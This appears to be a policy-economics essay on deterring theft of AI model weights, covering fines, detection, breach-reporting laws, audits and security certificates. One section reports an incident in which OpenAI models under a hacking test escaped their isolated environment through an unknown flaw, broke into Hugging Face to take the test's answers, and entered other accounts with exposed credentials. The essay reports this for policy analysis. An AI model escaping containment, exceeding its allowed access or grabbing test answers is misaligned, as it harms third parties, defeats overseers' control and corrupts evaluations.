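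Shavell's earlier analysis suggests fining a lab only if it was careless. A smaller fine is then enough, because a lab that meets the required standard avoids it completely. Suppose the standard is $180 million of well-spent security. Meeting it costs the example lab $200 million a year, including its own remaining expected loss. A fine of about $10.1 billion makes falling short equally expensive, and any larger fine makes compliance the better choice. But someone then has to establish how careful the lab was, which is the problem the breach fine was supposed to avoid. An investigator tracing an actual theft does have more evidence than an inspector on a routine visit.

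### How often thefts come to light

Nobody has measured the probability of detecting theft of model weights, so 0.2 is an assumption. Someone has to notice the theft and trace it to the lab, and the regulator has to be able to prove it. If each of these three steps had a 60 per cent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the overall probability would be about 22 per cent.

The best recent evidence on how long intrusions go unnoticed covers companies in general. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Google's incident-response business in 2025. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Spies went unnoticed for much longer, with a median of 122 days, as did North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at the companies they target. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden entry point that attackers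 plant on network equipment, went unnoticed for 393 days on average.

Victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of cases, outsiders alerted them in 34 per cent, and the attackers announced it in the remaining 14 per cent. Ransomware attackers lock up a company's systems and announce themselves to demand payment, and these announcements accounted for 44 per cent of discoveries in ransomware cases. Someone who wants to use stolen weights quietly would not announce the theft. Excluding the attackers' announcements, victims made about 60 per cent of the discoveries and relied on outsiders for the rest.

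All these figures leave out intrusions that nobody found. Mandiant investigates after someone has noticed a problem, so an undetected theft affects neither its medians nor its percentages. Suppose thieves rob 100 labs, and 20 of the labs learn of the theft after a median of 122 days. The published figure would be 122 days, although the other 80 labs would never learn of the theft. The omission matters most for the best attackers, whose successes are the least likely to enter the data. A shorter median could even mean that investigators were missing more of the long intrusions.

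A theft by a state can leave investigators little evidence. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that espionage groups favour equipment such as routers, which usually lack the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers and have too little storage to keep many traces of an attack. Many companies delete their activity logs after 90 days, long before anyone discovers a typical BRICKSTORM intrusion, and Mandiant found skilled attackers wiping logs themselves. A lab might know that someone had been inside its network but be unable to tell whether they had copied the weights, and a regulator could not then impose a fine under a law that requires proof of theft.

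The chance that regulators detect a theft by a capable state could therefore be well below 0.2. If it is 0.02, the ideal fine for the example lab is $450 billion, which no start-up could pay. A lab able to pay at most $20 billion would then spend only $55 million a year on security, compared with $121 million if the chance were 0.2. Poor detection is a much bigger obstacle than limited assets, and each worsens the effect of the other.

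Late discovery weakens the fine further. The harm from a theft may appear only years later, once the thief has built something with the model. A lab that discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year values a $45 billion fine due in five years at about $28 billion today, and would spend $142 million on security instead of $180 million. The regulator could restore the incentive by raising the fine to about $72 billion. But by the time the fine is due, the executives who made the decision may have left, and the company may no longer exist.

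### Luck and the clean record

A large, rare fine distinguishes very poorly between careful and careless labs. The example lab has a 1.3 per cent chance each year of a theft that leads to a fine if it spends $43 million, and a 0.4 per cent chance if it spends $180 million. Over ten years, about 88 in every 100 labs that underspent would pay nothing, while four in every 100 that spent the right amount would pay a $45 billion fine.

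If the fine worked perfectly, every lab would spend the right amount on security, including the labs that were fined. Economists can accept this because they see the fine as a price for causing harm, not a verdict on conduct. But a government might find it hard to bankrupt an important company that had done nothing wrong, and a lab that expected leniency would take the threat less seriously.

Bearing risk also makes people who dislike it worse off. Polinsky and Shavell show that dislike of risk usually lowers the best fine, because a smaller fine imposes less risk and cautious people are easier to deter. Large companies with many shareholders may not mind risk much, and their managers may think mainly about their own time in charge. An executive who runs the example lab for five years on a $43 million budget has only a 6 per cent chance of facing the fine.

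A clean record was weak evidence of care even in the earlier comparison, where the careless lab had a 20 per cent chance of theft each year. It is weaker still when the alternative to a careful lab is one that merely spends too little. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a lab is equally likely to be spending $43 million or $180 million. The chance of five years without a detected theft is 93.8 per cent at the lower budget and 98.0 per cent at the higher one. After five such years, the probability that the lab is spending $180 million is 0.980/(0.980 + 0.938), or about 51 per cent.

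Perfect detection would raise the regulator's confidence that the lab was careful, after five years without a theft, only to about 56 per cent, because even an underspending lab has a 72 per cent chance of going five years without one. The regulator would need around 250 years without a detected theft to become 90 per cent sure that the lab was careful, or 49 years if every theft were detected. A proven theft would be stronger evidence, but would still leave a 24 per cent chance that the lab had been careful.

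### Fines that distort what the lab buys

A fine based on the average detection probability can skew a lab's defenses toward the thieves who are easiest to detect. Suppose half of all thefts from the example lab would be by criminals, with a detection probability of 0.38, and half by states, with a detection probability of 0.02. The average is still 0.2, so the formula still gives a fine of $45 billion. But the lab expects to pay $17.1 billion for each theft by criminals and only $0.9 billion for each theft by a state, although either would cost other people $9 billion. It will therefore spend too much on protection against criminals and too little on measures that work mainly against states, such as isolated networks. To correct this, the regulator would have to identify the thief and fine the lab about $24 billion for a theft by criminals and $450 billion for a theft by a state.

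Liability can distort security even when nothing is hidden. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) models a software company that can spend on preventing attacks and on finding flaws before hackers do. When the company announces a flaw it has found, expert customers can protect themselves at their own expense. If the company is liable for all the damage its customers suffer, it spends too much on finding flaws, because it ignores what customers spend on precautions. It also spends too little on preventing attacks, because it expects to catch problems later.

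In Lam's model, the best policy combines a minimum standard for preventing attacks with liability for only part of the damage. This result assumes that customers and courts can observe the company's investments, so it does not solve the regulator's hidden-action problem. Lam notes that full liability would work by itself if it also covered the cost of customers' precautions. Fines for AI labs should likewise count the cost of other parties' precautions as part of the external loss. After a theft of model weights, banks and hospitals might spend heavily to defend themselves against new attacks, and a fine based only on the damage from successful attacks would be too small.

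In *Regulating Data Privacy and Cybersecurity*, Lam and Seifert (2023) studied a company that can share its customers' data with another business. If it does, a breach at the company also causes damage at the second business. The company spends too little on security whether or not it shares the data. Making it liable for the damage at both businesses helps only if the liability stops it from sharing. A minimum security standard works in some cases, but in others it leads the company to share data when it shouldn't. AI labs face a comparable choice when they decide how many contractors and cloud providers may hold or use their weights. A fine or standard could change that decision as well as the security budget.

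### Raising the fine

Legislatures often cap fines, and they could lift the caps to strengthen deterrence. This would change nothing for a lab that cannot pay more than the current maximum. It would help with richer labs, but Polinsky and Shavell note that severe penalties may make juries less willing to convict and make offenders work harder to avoid detection. If doubling the fine halved the probability of detection, the lab's expected penalty would stay the same.

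Improving detection is more promising. If regulators caught and proved three thefts in five, the ideal fine for the example lab would fall from $45 billion to $15 billion. Becker discusses a common belief among judges that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like taking risks. Early American data on seven serious crimes fitted that pattern, but crimes such as burglary and robbery are weak evidence about how companies behave.

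Prison is another way to punish someone who can't pay a fine. Polinsky and Shavell show that fines should come first, because a fine only transfers money while prison leaves everyone worse off. A prison sentence that followed any theft, regardless of fault, would sometimes jail the managers of careful labs. If only careless managers could be jailed and everyone complied, the threat would do very little harm, but enforcing it would still require proof of carelessness.

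Trout gives a different reason to doubt that huge fines would change much. He suspects that if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident, their chief executives would carry on much as before. In his view, the race to dominate the market distorts decisions more than limited assets do, especially at start-ups that could fail if they fell behind. This is an intuition rather than a measurement, but it is plausible. Raising security spending from $43 million to $180 million lowers the example lab's yearly chance of a fine by 0.9 percentage points. If the fine would destroy the company, a lab that cared mainly about survival would refuse the extra security if it raised the yearly chance of commercial failure by more than 0.9 points.

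### Trusting reputation and the value of the weights

A theft would cost a lab customers and valuable intellectual property, but in the example these losses don't close the gap without a fine. They are already included in the lab's $1 billion private loss. If that loss were $5 billion and the external loss stayed the same, the lab would spend $121 million a year on security instead of $43 million. The public would want it to spend $217 million, so a large gap would remain.

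Reputation has the same weakness as a fine, since customers can punish a lab only for thefts they hear about. If one theft in five becomes public, the reputational damage would have to reach $45 billion to close the gap. The major breaches that Gordon and colleagues studied usually did no lasting financial harm.

Reputation motivates a company most when the people at risk are its customers, because they can take their business elsewhere. Trout's review of the economic literature found that reputation can often make up for what buyers don't know about a product's safety, though less well as competition increases. But many victims of a theft of model weights would not be customers. Trout also warns that a disaster at one AI company would damage the whole industry's reputation. Each lab would bear only part of that damage, so each has too little reason to prevent it.

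### Fining minor incidents

The most promising alternative is to penalise smaller, more frequent failures, such as a stranger getting into an employee's account or a researcher copying the weights to an unapproved machine. If the same security effort prevents both these failures and theft, the regulator can use the failures to judge the risk of theft.

Suppose the example lab has 100 minor incidents for every theft and the regulator learns of half of them. A fine of $180 million for each known incident then gives the lab the same incentive as a $45 billion fine for a theft. A lab spending $180 million on security would have two incidents a year and pay for one on average. A lab spending $43 million would have about six and pay for three, or roughly $569 million a year in fines. Both could probably afford the fines, and luck would matter much less. If incidents occur independently, a regulator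 who initially thought the lab equally likely to be careful or careless could be about 90 per cent confident that it was careful after one year with no known incidents. Reaching that confidence from thefts alone would take 250 years.

There is some evidence that small intrusions lead to large ones. Mandiant reports that some criminal groups specialise in getting into networks and then pass the access to others who do the serious damage. The median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In 30 per cent of ransomware attacks, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise. A lab that prevented minor intrusions would therefore probably be safer from criminals.

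Minor incidents are less closely connected to serious breaches when the attackers are spies. Kutscher reports that attackers now begin exploiting new software flaws, on average, an estimated seven days before the maker releases a patch. A state that enters through an unknown flaw in a router may cause no minor incident beforehand. A lab fined for minor incidents would buy the cheapest way to reduce them, such as better training against fraudulent phone calls, and could remain just as exposed to a capable state.

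The count of minor incidents would also come mostly from the lab's own monitoring. A lab that monitored its systems half as closely might halve its fines without preventing any incidents.

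## Writing breach-reporting rules that do not reward a lab for failing to look

A lab partly chooses how likely a regulator is to find out about a theft of its model weights. Access logs, alarms on outgoing data and staff who hunt for intruders help the lab notice a theft, but they also produce the evidence a regulator needs to impose a fine. Fining breaches therefore gives the lab a reason to monitor less. A duty to report thefts can reduce this problem or make it worse, depending on how the law treats a lab that did not know about a theft.

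### What better monitoring costs the lab

Suppose the example lab spends the public optimum of $180 million a year on security and faces the $45 billion breach fine. If better monitoring raises the probability of detecting a breach from 0.2 to 0.3, the lab's expected fines rise from $180 million to $270 million a year. Better monitoring therefore costs the lab an extra $90 million a year in expected fines, on top of the price of the monitoring itself.

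The lab would save money by looking less hard for thefts. If it let the detection probability fall to 0.1, thefts would cost it less, so it would also cut its security spending to $128 million. In total, it would save about $103 million a year. At a detection probability of 0.02, it would spend $67 million on security and save about $226 million.

The lab still has good reason to buy an alarm that stops a thief halfway through copying the weights, because it prevents the theft. But the lab has reason to skip monitoring that only reveals a completed theft, such as logs that go back for years, even though other people can use that information. Suppose a warning let banks and hospitals prepare, and so reduced the external loss from $9 billion to $6 billion. Raising the detection probability from 0.2 to 0.3 would then save them an average of $6 million a year, but the lab would pay $90 million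 in extra fines.

A regulator could reduce the fine for labs with better monitoring. At a detection probability of 0.3, the ideal fine is $30 billion, and the lab's expected fines return to $180 million. But the regulator would have to know how good each lab's monitoring was, and the effort a lab puts into monitoring is also hidden from the regulator.

### When a lab will report a theft it knows about

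Now suppose the lab has discovered a theft that nobody outside knows about. Let R be the cost of reporting it, including lawsuits, lost customers and any fine. If the lab conceals the theft, it pays nothing unless the truth comes out, which happens with probability q. It then pays a larger amount, P. The lab has a financial reason to report only if

q × P > R

An exposed lab usually bears the reporting costs it hoped to avoid, R, plus a penalty for concealment, S, so P = R + S. The condition then becomes S > R(1 − q)/q, where q is the chance of exposure. If that chance is one in five, the penalty for concealment has to be more than four times the cost of reporting.

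A large breach fine makes this condition almost impossible to meet. If reporting a theft triggers the $45 billion fine, the additional penalty for concealment has to exceed $180 billion. If the breach fine already takes everything the lab can pay, an additional penalty for concealment will have no effect.

The regulator could instead fine the lab less for thefts it reports. Suppose outsiders expose one theft in five without the lab's help. A lab that conceals a theft expects to pay a fifth of $45 billion, or $9 billion, so it will report if the fine for a reported theft is slightly lower. If going public also costs it $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the reduced fine has to be below about $8.6 billion. The lab now expects to pay about $9 billion per theft whether it reports the theft or never notices it. It still has reason to spend $180 million on security, and better monitoring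 no longer adds to its fines.

Full immunity for reported thefts would go too far, because it would reward labs for detecting thefts but weaken their incentive to prevent them. A lab that noticed and reported 60 per cent of thefts would spend $116 million on security, while a lab that noticed and reported all of them would spend only $43 million, the same as if there were no fine.

How well the reduced fine works also depends on how many thefts outsiders expose. If they expose only one in 50 and the lab can pay at most $20 billion, concealing a theft costs it $400 million on average, so it will report only if the reduced fine is lower than that. Its reports would still be useful as warnings, but a fine that small would prevent few thefts.

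### Audits and honest ignorance

A regulator can raise the chance of exposure by auditing firms at random. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, modelled a breach-reporting law backed by such audits. In their model, two identical firms each decide how much to spend on preventing breaches and whether to report those they detect. A breach at one firm can spread to the other. Reporting is costly to the firm, but the authority uses the reports to advise other firms, which makes attacks less likely to spread. The authority also audits some firms that have reported nothing, and an audit always finds any breach that occurred.

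The firms report only if the probability of an audit is at least

disclosure cost / (disclosure cost + sanction)

This is the condition derived above, with audits exposing the breaches. Laube and Böhme set both the direct cost of a breach and the sanction at 1. If disclosure costs 0.2, firms report once the chance of an audit reaches about 17 per cent. Audits below that rate produce no reports, but they can still lead firms to spend more on prevention because a breach has become more expensive. Very frequent audits push prevention spending above the social optimum.

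In the model, an audit cannot reveal whether a firm concealed a breach or never noticed it, so the authority punishes both alike. This gives firms a reason to look, though it seems unfair to honest ones. If the chance of an audit is 50 per cent, a firm that misses a breach expects to pay 0.6, half of the combined disclosure cost and sanction, while a firm that detects and reports it pays 0.2. If the authority punished only deliberate concealment, a firm that missed the breach would expect to pay 0.1, half of the disclosure cost, and would do better not to look.

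Firms in Laube and Böhme's model cannot act on this incentive because the model assumes that they miss 20 per cent of breaches. It also ignores the cost of detection tools. Its cost formula nevertheless implies that firms would shift some money from prevention to detection if they could. With a 50 per cent chance of an audit, perfect detection lowers the average cost of a breach from 1.28 to 1.2. If attacks did not spread between firms, that would reduce a firm's optimal prevention spending by about 5 per cent. If audits are too rare to make reporting worthwhile, better detection saves the firm nothing.

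In the model, honest reporting raises welfare when disclosure costs are low, attacks spread easily and the authority uses the reports well. Undetected breaches reduce this benefit because the authority has less information to pass on. The journal version, *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016), concluded that it may be difficult to set sanctions so that reporting laws do more good than harm, even under optimistic assumptions.

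That conclusion may be too pessimistic for weight theft, because the model includes only the firms' costs and most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people. But the assumption that audits find every breach is much too optimistic. If an audit found only one theft in four, the example with a disclosure cost of 0.2 would require a 67 per cent chance of an audit instead of 17 per cent.

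### Evidence that companies conceal breaches

Share prices suggest that some firms hid serious breaches despite notification laws. Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti (2014) treated concealment as a minor problem in *Public disclosure of data breaches*. They left concealed breaches out of their model and noted that privacy lawyers said firms were keenly aware of the consequences of breaking these laws.

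In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne summarised their study of attacks on publicly traded companies between 2010 and 2015. They compared attacks that companies disclosed immediately with attacks the companies knew about but hid until outsiders discovered them.

| Average fall in share price | Company disclosed the attack | Outsiders discovered a hidden attack |
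|---|---|---|
| In the first three days | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| In the first month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

The simplest explanation is that companies hid the worse attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself, but the hidden attacks also looked more severe on the companies' own damage estimates and on an index based on the source of the breach and the type and number of stolen records. Amir, Levi and Livne estimated from the difference in share-price falls that managers disclose an attack when investors already see a 40 per cent chance that one has happened. That figure depends on a theory of how managers decide, so it is less reliable than the price falls. The data also exclude attacks that never became public.

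Investors would probably have less reason to suspect a theft of model weights. Many of the breaches in the data involved customers' records, and customers or card companies sometimes noticed the resulting fraud and reported it. Stolen weights don't lead to fraudulent charges that customers could notice.

Clear legal duties to report seem to help. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an undisclosed attack where state law clearly required a report than where they had discretion.

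Companies that do report may misstate when they learned of the breach. *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* (Lin and She, 2025) tracked insiders' share sales around the date each firm said it had discovered a breach, using 250 incidents from 2010 to 2021. Sales rose sharply in the ten trading days before that date and then returned to normal. About 24 per cent of the incidents showed extra sales, which suggests that someone at those firms already knew. An insider might have sold on an early suspicion while the firm honestly dated the discovery from its confirmation. But suspicious dates were more common when the breach was severe or the firm faced a reporting deadline, which is consistent with firms misstating the date to gain time.

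### What triggers a report

American state laws on AI incidents set a very high threshold for reporting stolen weights. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition. A theft could also count under a separate category for catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, but only after the harm had occurred.

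Under these definitions, a lab could watch a foreign intelligence service copy its best model and have no duty under either law to report it. If someone later used the model to injure people, the lab would have to report only after it learned of the injuries and connected them to its own stolen weights, which would be too late to help the victims much.

Many American states apply a milder harm condition to ordinary data breaches, excusing a company from notifying customers if it concludes that a breach is unlikely to harm them. In *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017) analysed about 1,500 breaches from 2014 and 2015 and compared states with different rules, adjusting for the number of firms each state had in each sector. They found that the exemption reduced the number of publicly reported breaches by 21 per cent, assuming that firms in the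 same sector are equally likely to suffer a breach in every state. A reduction is unsurprising, since the company itself decides whether it is exempt.

In the same study, neither caps on penalties nor customers' right to sue had a significant effect. Every state had some penalty for failing to notify, so this result does not show that penalties are useless. But it fits the reporting condition, in which a larger penalty achieves little if exposure is unlikely.

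Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that labs should have to report model theft even if it has harmed nobody. They point out that officials often need a report to find out whether an incident was dangerous, so a law should not require proof of danger before a lab files one. A good trigger for reporting would be a fact the lab can check, such as an unauthorised copy of the weights or an unexplained transfer large enough to contain them.

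A lower threshold would produce more reports, including false alarms, but the number would probably be manageable. The example lab would have about two minor incidents a year at the public optimum, given the rate assumed earlier. A short notice for each would cost little compared with the lab's security budget.

The event that starts the clock matters more than the length of the deadline. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, which makes it harder to wait for certainty. Under both laws, the clock never starts if a lab never looks for incidents. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a simple notice first and a full report after the emergency, which would also weaken the motive for misdating that Lin and She found.

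### OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a serious incident that it arguably had no legal duty to report. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, said that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

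The models took test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and OpenAI described no loss of its own weights. The incident is still a useful test of the reporting laws because it shows what a lab does when it has discretion.

Arnold and Llerena explain why the incident may not have had to be reported. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three require kinds of harm that did not occur. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The incident arguably met some of those conditions but probably not all. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, would not clearly have covered it either. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill requires reports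 of only a few kinds of event, and only outside "structured testing".

OpenAI deserves some credit for the disclosure. A week later it added that its models had also used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other services during the incident, a detail it could have left out. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions, so OpenAI was likely to be exposed if it kept quiet. Its decision fits the condition for reporting, but it is little evidence of what a lab would do if it alone knew about a theft.

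Hugging Face, the victim, also gave its own account. It traced the first access to a malicious dataset, while OpenAI said its models had used stolen credentials and an unknown flaw to get in. The Record called the two attack paths materially different. In August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported earlier signs of trouble that OpenAI's July statement had not mentioned. After a theft of model weights, the thief would be the only other party who knew what had happened, so a regulator would have much more trouble checking the lab's story.

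### A duty to monitor

A breach-reporting law must specify how to treat a lab that didn't know about a theft. Punishing every unreported theft gives labs a reason to look, but it also punishes a careful lab that was fooled by a very skilled thief. Excusing every lab that didn't know rewards those that chose not to find out. The regulator can avoid both problems by requiring specific monitoring and penalising labs that lack it, whether or not a theft has occurred.

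The law could require labs to log all access to the weights, store the logs where an intruder cannot erase them, and keep them for at least two years. The common 90-day retention period would be too short for intrusions like BRICKSTORM. Preserved logs would also let an investigator check when the lab first received an alert.

A lab can keep logs that nobody reads. A regulator could test for this by staging thefts, in which authorised testers copy a decoy file that the monitoring system treats as real weights. If the lab misses the theft, its monitoring has failed. If it notices the theft but files no report, the regulator knows that it concealed what might have been a real one.

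Staged thefts would also greatly increase the chance that a lab is caught if it conceals a theft. The example lab has a real theft about once in 50 years at the public optimum. With one staged theft a year, about 98 per cent of successful copying attempts would be tests, and a lab that couldn't tell them from real thefts would be foolish to conceal one. In practice, the lab might recognise a test after a few days of investigation, so the rule would have to require a first notice within hours. The tests would also give outsiders access close to the weights, which is itself a risk.

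### Keeping reports confidential

Much of the harm a lab suffers from reporting a breach comes from publicity, so confidential reports are easier to obtain. In Laube and Böhme's model, lowering the disclosure cost from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the required chance of an audit from 17 per cent to about 5 per cent. California and Illinois both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and let officials pass the reports to the federal government.

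But secrecy removes some of the reputational pressure on labs to prevent thefts, and people endangered by a stolen model can't prepare for an attack if they don't know about the theft. In Bisogni and colleagues' data, states whose attorneys general published breach notifications had 43 per cent more publicly known breaches. Much of that difference came from the publication itself, so it is not evidence that publicity made companies more honest with officials.

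A sensible compromise would be to keep the first report confidential while the lab fixes the vulnerability, let officials warn likely victims immediately, and publish the main facts later. California's law instead provides for an annual summary of anonymised, combined incident information, starting in 2027. Such a summary may protect a company in an industry with thousands of firms, but there are only a handful of leading AI labs, so one detailed enough to be useful could easily reveal which lab had the incident. A lab would consider that risk when deciding whether to report.

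## Judging what certificates and published security claims reveal

Breach reports reach a regulator only after something has gone wrong. A careful lab might prefer to show its care beforehand, with a certificate, a test result or a published security policy. Economists call such evidence a signal if a careful lab can produce it more easily than a careless one. Careless labs can buy certificates and publish policies too, so a regulator needs to know how much harder doing so is for them.

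### When a signal separates careful labs from careless ones

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained signals with an example about education. Some workers produce 1 unit and others 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Schooling teaches nothing useful, but each year takes 1 unit of effort for the less productive workers and half a unit for the more productive ones. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers study, because a raise of 1 is worth 0.75 units of effort to them. The others don't, because they would need 1.5 units of effort to get the same raise. Any requirement between one and two years separates the groups. If it were shorter, everyone would study, and if it were longer, nobody would, so employers would learn nothing.

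Workers in Spence's job-market signaling model cannot change how productive they are, so the model concerns hidden information. A lab's security effort is a hidden action because the lab chooses it. If a lab can get a certificate only after making the effort, the certificate makes that effort visible to regulators and customers, who can then reward it.

A certificate has to be worth a lot to change a lab's behaviour. The example lab gains $93.5 million a year by spending $43 million on security instead of $180 million. Suppose a certificate costs $2 million a year in fees, and a lab that spends $180 million always passes. If a lab that spends $43 million always fails, the certificate has to be worth more than $95.5 million a year, perhaps because governments buy only from certified labs. If the lab that spends $43 million passes half the time, the certificate has to be worth more than $187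 million a year. If it passes nine times in ten, the certificate has to be worth more than $935 million.

Making the certificate more valuable doesn't help if the lab can pay to pass the test without improving its security, for example by hiring consultants to write documents and coach staff. If that guaranteed a pass for less than $93.5 million a year, the lab would do it however much the certificate was worth.

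Some expensive actions reveal little about security. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause suggests that OpenAI cares about risk, but it is little evidence of how well the company protects its weights, because the delay would set back a lab with weak security about as much as one with strong security.

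### Why silence does not give a careless lab away

Two papers from 1981, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, suggest that labs might reveal their security without a law requiring it. Imagine five labs, one at each of RAND's security levels, and customers who know this but not which lab is which. If no lab discloses its level, customers assume each is at the average, SL3. The labs at SL4 and SL5 then gain by proving their levels. Customers now know that the remaining labs average SL2, so the lab at SL3 proves its level too. The last two labs average 1.5, so the lab at SL2 does the same. Only the lab at SL1 stays silent, and customers can infer its level from its silence.

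The public still relies on outsiders' estimates of AI labs' security levels. The argument for disclosure assumes that customers can check what a lab discloses, but a lab could easily announce that it had reached security level 4 (SL4), and nobody could quickly prove it wrong. Laws against false statements help only if the lab's claim is precise enough to be false.

The argument also assumes that disclosure is harmless, but details of a lab's defences can help an attacker. On a web page about its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists fake model weights among the traps it planned for intruders. A thief who learned which files were fake would avoid them. Anthropic therefore described its controls only in general terms. In the five-lab example, suppose disclosing its defences harms a lab as much as if customers rated it one level lower. The labs at SL4 and SL5 would still disclose, but the other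 three could stay silent, and customers would treat all three as SL2.

Companies can also stay silent because outsiders may not know whether they have anything to disclose, as Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explained. Suppose each of the five labs has only a 50 per cent chance of holding convincing evidence of its level. A silent lab may then be hiding a low level or may simply lack evidence. Customers would reasonably estimate its level at about 2.6, so labs that know they are at SL1 or SL2 do better by saying nothing.

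This fits AI labs well, because even experts disagree about what it takes to stop a capable state. A lab can also be wrong about its own safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked for eleven months a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen a model's use, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap did not concern weight theft, but it makes honest ignorance about security more plausible.

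If outsiders excuse a lab for having no evidence about its security, a lab that suspects a review would go badly has a reason not to commission one. Fines for breaches discourage monitoring in much the same way. A regulator could remove the excuse by requiring every leading lab to have the same review. Refusing to share the result would then look bad.

### A model in which customers cannot see security

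*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022) models firms that protect their clients' money or data when clients cannot see how much the firms spend on security. The model includes an attacker, two or more competing firms, and many clients.

The attacker moves first and chooses who will bear the loss from a successful attack. Stealing funds from customers' accounts hurts mainly the clients, while locking up a firm's computers for ransom hurts mainly the firm. Each firm then chooses its security spending and its fee. Clients choose a firm based on its fee and on how secure they think it is. Finally the attacker, who can see each firm's security, decides how hard to attack. The chance of success is

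attack effort / (attack effort + security)

Clients would pay a higher fee for better security if they could see it. Since they can't, a firm that spent money protecting them would have to raise its fee without being able to show them why. The attacker knows this and targets only the clients. In equilibrium, firms spend nothing on security and every attack succeeds.

Ahnert and colleagues then let firms buy a rating that reveals their spending perfectly. No firm buys one, but security still improves. If the attacker kept aiming only at clients, some firm would buy a rating and win all the business. To prevent this, the attacker shifts part of the loss onto the firms, just enough that the firms protect themselves and clients gain nothing by moving to a rated firm.

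The table gives a numerical example. Each firm holds $100 million that an attacker could steal and keep, and a unit of security costs the firm as much as a unit of attack effort costs the attacker. The net benefit is the money that stays safe minus the cost of security.

| What clients can learn | Security spending per firm | Chance an attack succeeds | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 100% | $0 |
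| Ratings are available but double the cost of security | $2 million | 85% | $12.5 million |
| Ratings are available and add 10% to the cost of security | $12 million | 65% | $23 million |
| Everything | $25 million | 50% | $25 million |

In the model, cheap ratings achieve about 91 per cent of the possible benefit even though nobody uses them, so having few rated firms in a market does not prove that ratings are useless. The model also predicts more breaches in industries where proving security is expensive.

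Two kinds of regulation achieve the full benefit in the model. If the law requires each firm to spend at least $25 million, clients know that no firm spends less, and the firms have no reason to spend more. If firms have to reimburse clients for all their losses, each firm protects its clients' money as if it were its own, and the attacker gains nothing by choosing one victim over the other.

Both results assume away much of the regulator's problem. One assumes that every firm obeys the minimum, which requires someone to enforce it because clients cannot see what firms spend. The other assumes that every breach leads to a liability payment, but real payments may be much smaller than the losses. Ahnert and colleagues point to the 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. The settlement set aside about $2.89 for each affected person, while the average case of identity theft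 that year cost $1,038. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, since most of the 147 million people affected probably did not suffer identity theft, but average losses for about one in 360 of them would use up the money.

The model also leaves out victims who are not the firm's clients, and they would bear most of the harm from a theft of model weights. Suppose such outsiders always bore 90 per cent of the loss, as with the example lab. A firm in the table would then spend only $250,000, and 95 per cent of attacks would succeed. A rating would do little to raise this spending, because the outsiders pay the firm no fees. A lab's signal therefore has to matter to someone who can reward the lab on the public's behalf, such as a regulator or a government buyer.

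### What happened with other certificates

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Edelman tested trust seals, the badges that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman compared certified sites with data from a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe did little to check applicants, so a bad site could get the seal about as easily as a good one and had more to gain from it. Sites certified by the Better Business Bureau, which was more selective, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

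A weak certificate can therefore leave someone who trusts it worse off than having no certificate at all. Leading AI labs are much easier to scrutinise than thousands of obscure websites, so a regulator is unlikely to be misled as badly. But the study shows that a certificate's popularity is no evidence of its quality.

The results for Cyber Essentials, a British scheme covering basic measures such as firewalls and software updates, look much better. The government says that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. But careful organisations are more likely to apply. Suppose careful firms have a 1 per cent chance of a claim each year and careless firms 12 per cent. If all the careful firms apply and none of the careless ones do, certified firms will make 92 per cent fewer claims than uncertified firms even if the certificate changes nothing.

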